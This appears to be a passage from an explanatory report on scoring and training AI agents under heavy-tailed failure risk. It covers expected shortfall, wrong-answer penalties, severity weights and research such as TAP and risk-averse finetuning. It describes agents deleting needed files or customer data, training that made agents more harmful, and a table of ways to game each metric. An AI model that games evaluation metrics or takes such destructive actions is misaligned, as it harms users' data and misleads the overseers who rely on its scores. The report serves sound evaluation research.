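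The interquartile mean describes typical performance well but doesn't show how bad the worst runs are. If a quarter of an agent's runs ended in disaster, its interquartile mean would be the same as if those runs had been slightly below average. The 2021 paper also proposed two summaries that keep more information about poor runs. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a chosen minimum, so a worse failure counts for more. A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold, which is the pass rate at that threshold.

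Evaluations of language models mostly use ordinary averages. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual practice as reporting the share of correct answers. Inspect averages repeated attempts by default, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, and offers the median, the most common result, pass@k and pass^k as alternatives. lm-evaluation-harness, another popular program, counts only the first attempt by default, according to its *Scoring & Metrics*. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into a weighted average. The index described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is an exception. It uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

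These averages are already robust to severity, because most of the scores they combine are 0 or 1. Further trimming would only discard information. For example, the interquartile mean of 0/1 scores is 100% for every model with a pass rate of 75% or more. Taking the most common result of five attempts has a similar effect, since an agent that destroys data in two attempts still gets credit for the task.

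Medians can work better when scores are continuous and the extremes are noise. *FLARE* (2026), a method for evaluating models that turn text into numerical representations, uses the median because a few anomalous pairs of texts distorted the mean. The median gave the best rank correlation on 9 of 11 datasets, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.52 for the mean.

Robust statistics can also help with graders. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* describes how Inspect can have several models grade the same answer and use the most common verdict. Like Newcomb's readings, these grades are repeated measurements of one thing. If three graders estimate the cost of one accident at €9,000, €10,000 and €9 million, the median is a sensible estimate, provided someone checks whether the third grader noticed damage the others missed. The evaluator can then take the mean across accidents, so a real €9 million loss still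 counts in full.

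## Which evaluation and reward schemes hold up under heavy tails?

Four replacements for a plain pass rate account at least partly for how bad failures are: expected shortfall, penalties for wrong answers, severity weights, and a pass rate with a separate limit on severe failures. Each can catch heavy-tailed failures that a pass rate misses, but each also misses certain failures, and none can penalise a loss that hasn't happened yet.

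| Scheme | What it rewards | What data it needs | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall | Smaller losses in the worst cases | The size of every large loss | Add easy cases to dilute the worst ones |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Answering only when confident enough | Verdicts on answers, and the cost of a mistake | Decline every question, for a score of 0 |
| Severity weights | Fewer and milder failures, up to a cap | A severity grade for every failure | Fool the grader, or let the worst failures get worse |
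| Pass rate plus a limit on severe failures | Staying inside both limits | Enough cases to measure the rarer failures | Make the few permitted failures enormous |

### Expected shortfall as a score

For a loss L, expected shortfall is

min over c of c + E[(L − c)₊]/(1 − α)

Here α is the confidence level, not a tail index, so α = 0.95 gives the average of the worst 5% of cases. (L − c)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds c, or 0 if it doesn't. A small increase in c raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(L > c)/(1 − α) times that amount. The two effects cancel when 5% of losses exceed c, so the best c is the VaR. The second term then adds the average amount by which the worst 5% of losses exceed the VaR.

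This score reverses the pass-rate ranking of the two systems in the first section. For System A, the best c is 9.8 and the worst 5% of errors average 11.7. For System B, setting c = 10 gives 10 + 0.03 × 100/0.05 = 70. B's minimum is between 66 and 70, depending on how close its worst passing estimates are to the limit. If every error were capped at 1,000, B's minimum would still be about 30.

A also has the lower average error over all cases, unless B's passing estimates are nearly perfect. Even then, B's expected shortfall is at least 66. An insurer with millions of small, independent claims should prefer the lower average, but someone who could be ruined by a single loss should look at expected shortfall.

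Ranking systems this way takes much less data than measuring how bad they are. In a test of 1,000 cases, B would have about 30 failures. In half of these tests, B's estimated expected shortfall would be below about 30, less than half the true figure, but nearly all the tests would still rank B behind A.

Whoever chooses the test cases can manipulate the result. If B's developer doubled the number of cases by adding trivially easy ones, the failure rate would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and B's expected shortfall would drop to 40 or less.

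### Ranking language models by their worst outputs

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, compared how well 12 models followed instructions, using eight automatic measures on 5,000 examples. Under their main criterion, one model beats another if its worst outputs are better on average, whether they are the worst 1%, the worst half or any other share. Every risk-averse user would then prefer that model. Since real models rarely do better at every share, they ranked the models by how far each fell short of doing so.

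Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last on the tail-based ranking. Mean win rate, a common leaderboard score, counts how often a model beats the others but ignores how much it loses by, much as a pass rate ignores the size of each failure. But Flan-T5 also ranked near the bottom when the researchers compared the models' whole distributions, so the example is stronger evidence against counting wins than for looking only at the tail.

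The method also limits the effect of a terrible output by converting each measure to a percentile among all the models' outputs. The worst output gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly worse than the second worst.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Expected shortfall can also serve as a training objective. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a model mainly on its lowest-scoring answers. Liu, Wu and colleagues used this method in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) to train copies of Pythia-70M, a very small model, on different shares of their worst answers. The table compares two of the copies. Higher scores are better, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero.

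| Task | Answers scored | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Writing positive film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst answers on all three tasks. It lowered the broader average only for film reviews, by 0.10, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.25 between training runs on that task. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model whose level of caution users can adjust when they run it, and it did almost as well as models trained separately for each level.

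Counting only the worst cases did have drawbacks in a larger model. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) modified Safe RLHF, a method that limits the average harmfulness of a model's answers. They limited the whole distribution of harm instead, and tried several ways of weighting it. When only the worst cases counted, Qwen2.5-3B gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF, and its worst answers were less harmful. But its average harm was higher, and its answers were less helpful. A weighting that rose steadily towards the worst cases without ignoring the others gave 96% safe answers and about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. The model that judged safety had also guided the training, so these figures may be too favourable.

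### When a larger penalty makes no difference

In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 1,295 office tasks with hidden hazards. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might destroy files that someone needs. The agent can check for the hazard first, but doing so slightly lowers its reward. The hazard is present in about 12% of attempts.

Instead of expected shortfall, they used entropic risk, which for a reward r and a negative number β is

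(1/β) × log E[e^(βr)]

The exponential gives the lowest rewards most of the weight. If losses are heavy-tailed, the expectation is infinite, and every system with such losses gets the same infinitely bad score. Dong and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the rewards within each group of attempts at the same task.

The researchers compared their method, TAP, with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that maximises average reward. Harm is how often attempts with a hazard ended in damage, and completion is how often attempts without a hazard succeeded.

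| Model | Harm, untrained | Harm, GRPO | Harm, TAP | Completion, GRPO | Completion, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% | 99.5% | 94.8% |

Compared with before training, GRPO made every agent more dangerous and TAP made every agent safer. But harm was still common after TAP, and for OLMo-3-7B, simply instructing the untrained model to check first led to slightly less harm (80.0%) than TAP did. On a second benchmark, TAP eliminated harm for Qwen3-8B. TAP also had its largest drop in task completion relative to GRPO on that benchmark, where OLMo-3-7B completed 74.6% of tasks with TAP and 84.6% with GRPO.

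Multiplying GRPO's penalties by eight still left harm at 94–96%, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts and divides by the standard deviation. If nine attempts out of ten earn the same reward and one ends in disaster, the disaster always scores −3 and the others +0.33 after rescaling, whether the disaster's penalty was ten points or ten million. The rescaling can therefore erase differences in severity that a developer built into the rewards.

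TAP also rescales rewards, so in the same example the disaster scores −8.9 however large the loss. A group split evenly between two ordinary rewards gets about −1 and +1 under either method, so TAP gives the disaster about three times as much influence relative to everyday differences as the other method does. Agents therefore become more careful about rare failures but don't learn which ones are worst.

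In these tasks, acting without checking earned more reward on average, so GRPO was learning the behaviour it was rewarded for. The results therefore don't show that maximising an average is a mistake in itself. If a check deducts 1 point and always prevents a harm that would otherwise happen 10% of the time, checking gives the higher average reward whenever the penalty for the harm is more than 10 points. A penalty that accurately reflected the harm would have been enough if the algorithm had preserved its size.

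Tail-sensitive training can't recover severity if the reward doesn't record it. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0, the average loss over the worst 5% of answers is the failure rate divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. Systems A and B would get 0.91 and 0.60, which again puts B first. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore added up right-or-wrong scores over bundles of questions and gave the worst bundles more weight. They report better results than GRPO in maths and programming, but their "tail" consists of hard questions, not harmful answers.

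### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

Under a plain pass rate, a guess can only help, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and stating the rule in the question. For a model whose answer is correct with probability p, answering beats abstaining if

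p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, with 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one.

A single confidence threshold t is right only if all mistakes are equally bad. If a correct answer gains 1 and a mistake loses s, answering is worthwhile above a confidence of s/(1 + s). Suppose a benchmark sets t = 0.9 for every question. On a pub quiz question where a mistake loses 1, a model that is 80% sure will abstain, although answering would gain 0.6 on average. On a question about a drug dose where a mistake loses 999, a model that is 95% sure will answer and lose 49 on average.

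When the harm from mistakes is heavy-tailed, the right threshold is hard to set even for one type of question, because s has to equal the average harm from a mistake. If mistakes do as much harm as System B's failures, the average is 110 and the model should answer only when its confidence is above 99.1%. An evaluator who used the typical harm of 19 would set the threshold at 95%. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They argue that even arbitrary thresholds allow fair grading if the instructions state them.

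Models have responded poorly to the proposal in tests. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that never answers. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

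Without the added instruction, one version also made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions. For example, it would decline a question at a low threshold but answer it at a higher one, which no fixed beliefs could justify. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found in 2026 that four leading models abstained more as t rose, but all four still scored worse than always abstaining would have at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence influences whether models abstain, but that models only partly follow an instructed threshold. In one fitted model, a one-point rise in percentage confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions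 Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models continue to give wrong answers when the penalty far outweighs the possible gain.

A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model by withholding any answer whose estimated probability of being correct is below t. A higher threshold can then never produce more answers, but this method needs reliable probabilities. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on the test questions themselves, the filter beat the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5. When the adjustment was made on one set of questions and applied to another, the filter did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75.

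### Severity weights and their exchange rates

A severity-weighted score adds up a penalty for each failure. If each penalty equals the harm the failure causes, the average score is the expected loss, which is the right thing to minimize. In practice, a rubric sets the penalties, and so determines how many minor failures count as much as a severe one. Rabanser and colleagues count a severe violation as four minor ones. They designed their weights for measurement, but an agent trained on them would score better by committing one severe violation to avoid five minor ones.

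The cap causes a further problem when the score becomes a reward. Suppose an agent has deleted a customer's data, which already carries the maximum penalty of 1. It could try a risky repair that works one time in ten and otherwise destroys the backups too. Trying the repair lowers its expected penalty to 0.9, because destroying the backups adds nothing to the penalty. Removing the cap would let absurd grades affect training, so the developer has to choose between these risks.

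A grader's false alarms can add more to the total penalty than real accidents do. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 does severe damage, and the grader detects all of these but also reports severe damage in 1% of harmless runs. About 91% of the total penalty comes from harmless runs. A ranking based on these penalties mostly reflects how often each agent's style triggers a false alarm, and training would mostly teach agents to avoid that style. Having people review every run with the most severe grade would help, and would be affordable because there are few such runs.

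### A second, wider band

Standards for blood glucose meters combine a pass rate with a limit on larger errors. The FDA's 2020 guidance for home meters recommends that 95% of results fall within 15% and 99% within 20%. The 2013 edition of the international standard ISO 15197 sets its limit on larger errors by likely harm. It requires 99% of results to fall in the two mildest zones of a chart, based on doctors' judgments, that groups errors by how they would affect treatment.

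The FDA's second requirement tests the tail of a meter's errors. If the errors are normal and unbiased, a meter that just meets the first requirement has a standard deviation of 7.65%. This puts 99.1% of its results within 20%, so it should also meet the second requirement. If the errors beyond 15% follow a Pareto law instead, a meter that just meets the first requirement fails the second unless its tail index is at least 5.6.

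The same idea can catch System B if the second band is narrow enough. B has 98.6% of its estimates within 20 of the truth, so it would fail a 99% requirement at that width, while A would pass easily. But B has 99.1% of its estimates within 30, so B would pass if the second band were that wide.

However many bands a standard has, errors beyond the last one can be any size. A meter that is perfect 99.1% of the time and wildly wrong otherwise meets both FDA requirements. Limiting severe failures to 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100 would help, but by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the stricter limit takes about 300,000 runs without a severe failure instead of 300. A developer can also use the permitted failures to take the largest risks, as the investor with a VaR limit did.

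The hard safety constraint that Rabanser and colleagues recommend for agents plays a similar role. Such a constraint is easier to use for approving a finished system than for training one. Dong and colleagues added a limit on the harm rate to GRPO, with a penalty that grew for as long as the agent exceeded the limit. The harm rate on their office tasks was still 97–99%, but an evaluator could have refused to approve those agents.

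### Losses that have not happened yet

All four schemes calculate a score from outcomes, so a system with a rare, ruinous fault gets the same score as a safe one with the same record. Changing the weights, confidence level or band can't separate them. Similarly, a fund manager who sells disaster insurance has a record that doesn't show the risk until a disaster happens.

Inspection can distinguish them because it shows what a system can do. An engineer who finds that an agent holds a token for the whole account knows about the risk before the agent deletes anything, just as an investor who sees a fund's positions knows about the debt hidden in its options.

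Limits on possible damage work even if nobody has found the fault. The 48-hour delay that Railway added to deletions protects customers from untested agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) automates a similar precaution. Before an agent acts, the system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, and blocks the action if it seems too hard to reverse. On simulated customer service tasks, this raised the average task scores of four of six agents in the airline setting by 0.11 to 0.18. But scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of agent and setting, and stronger agents often did worse. Kang and colleagues note that the task score doesn't directly measure how much harm the system prevented.

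Liability gives a developer a reason to look for losses that no test has shown, because the developer will have to pay for them. But a company with €10 million in assets can pay at most €10 million, so an accident that costs €1 billion is no worse for its owners than one that costs €10 million. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the system because it has to set a premium before any accident.
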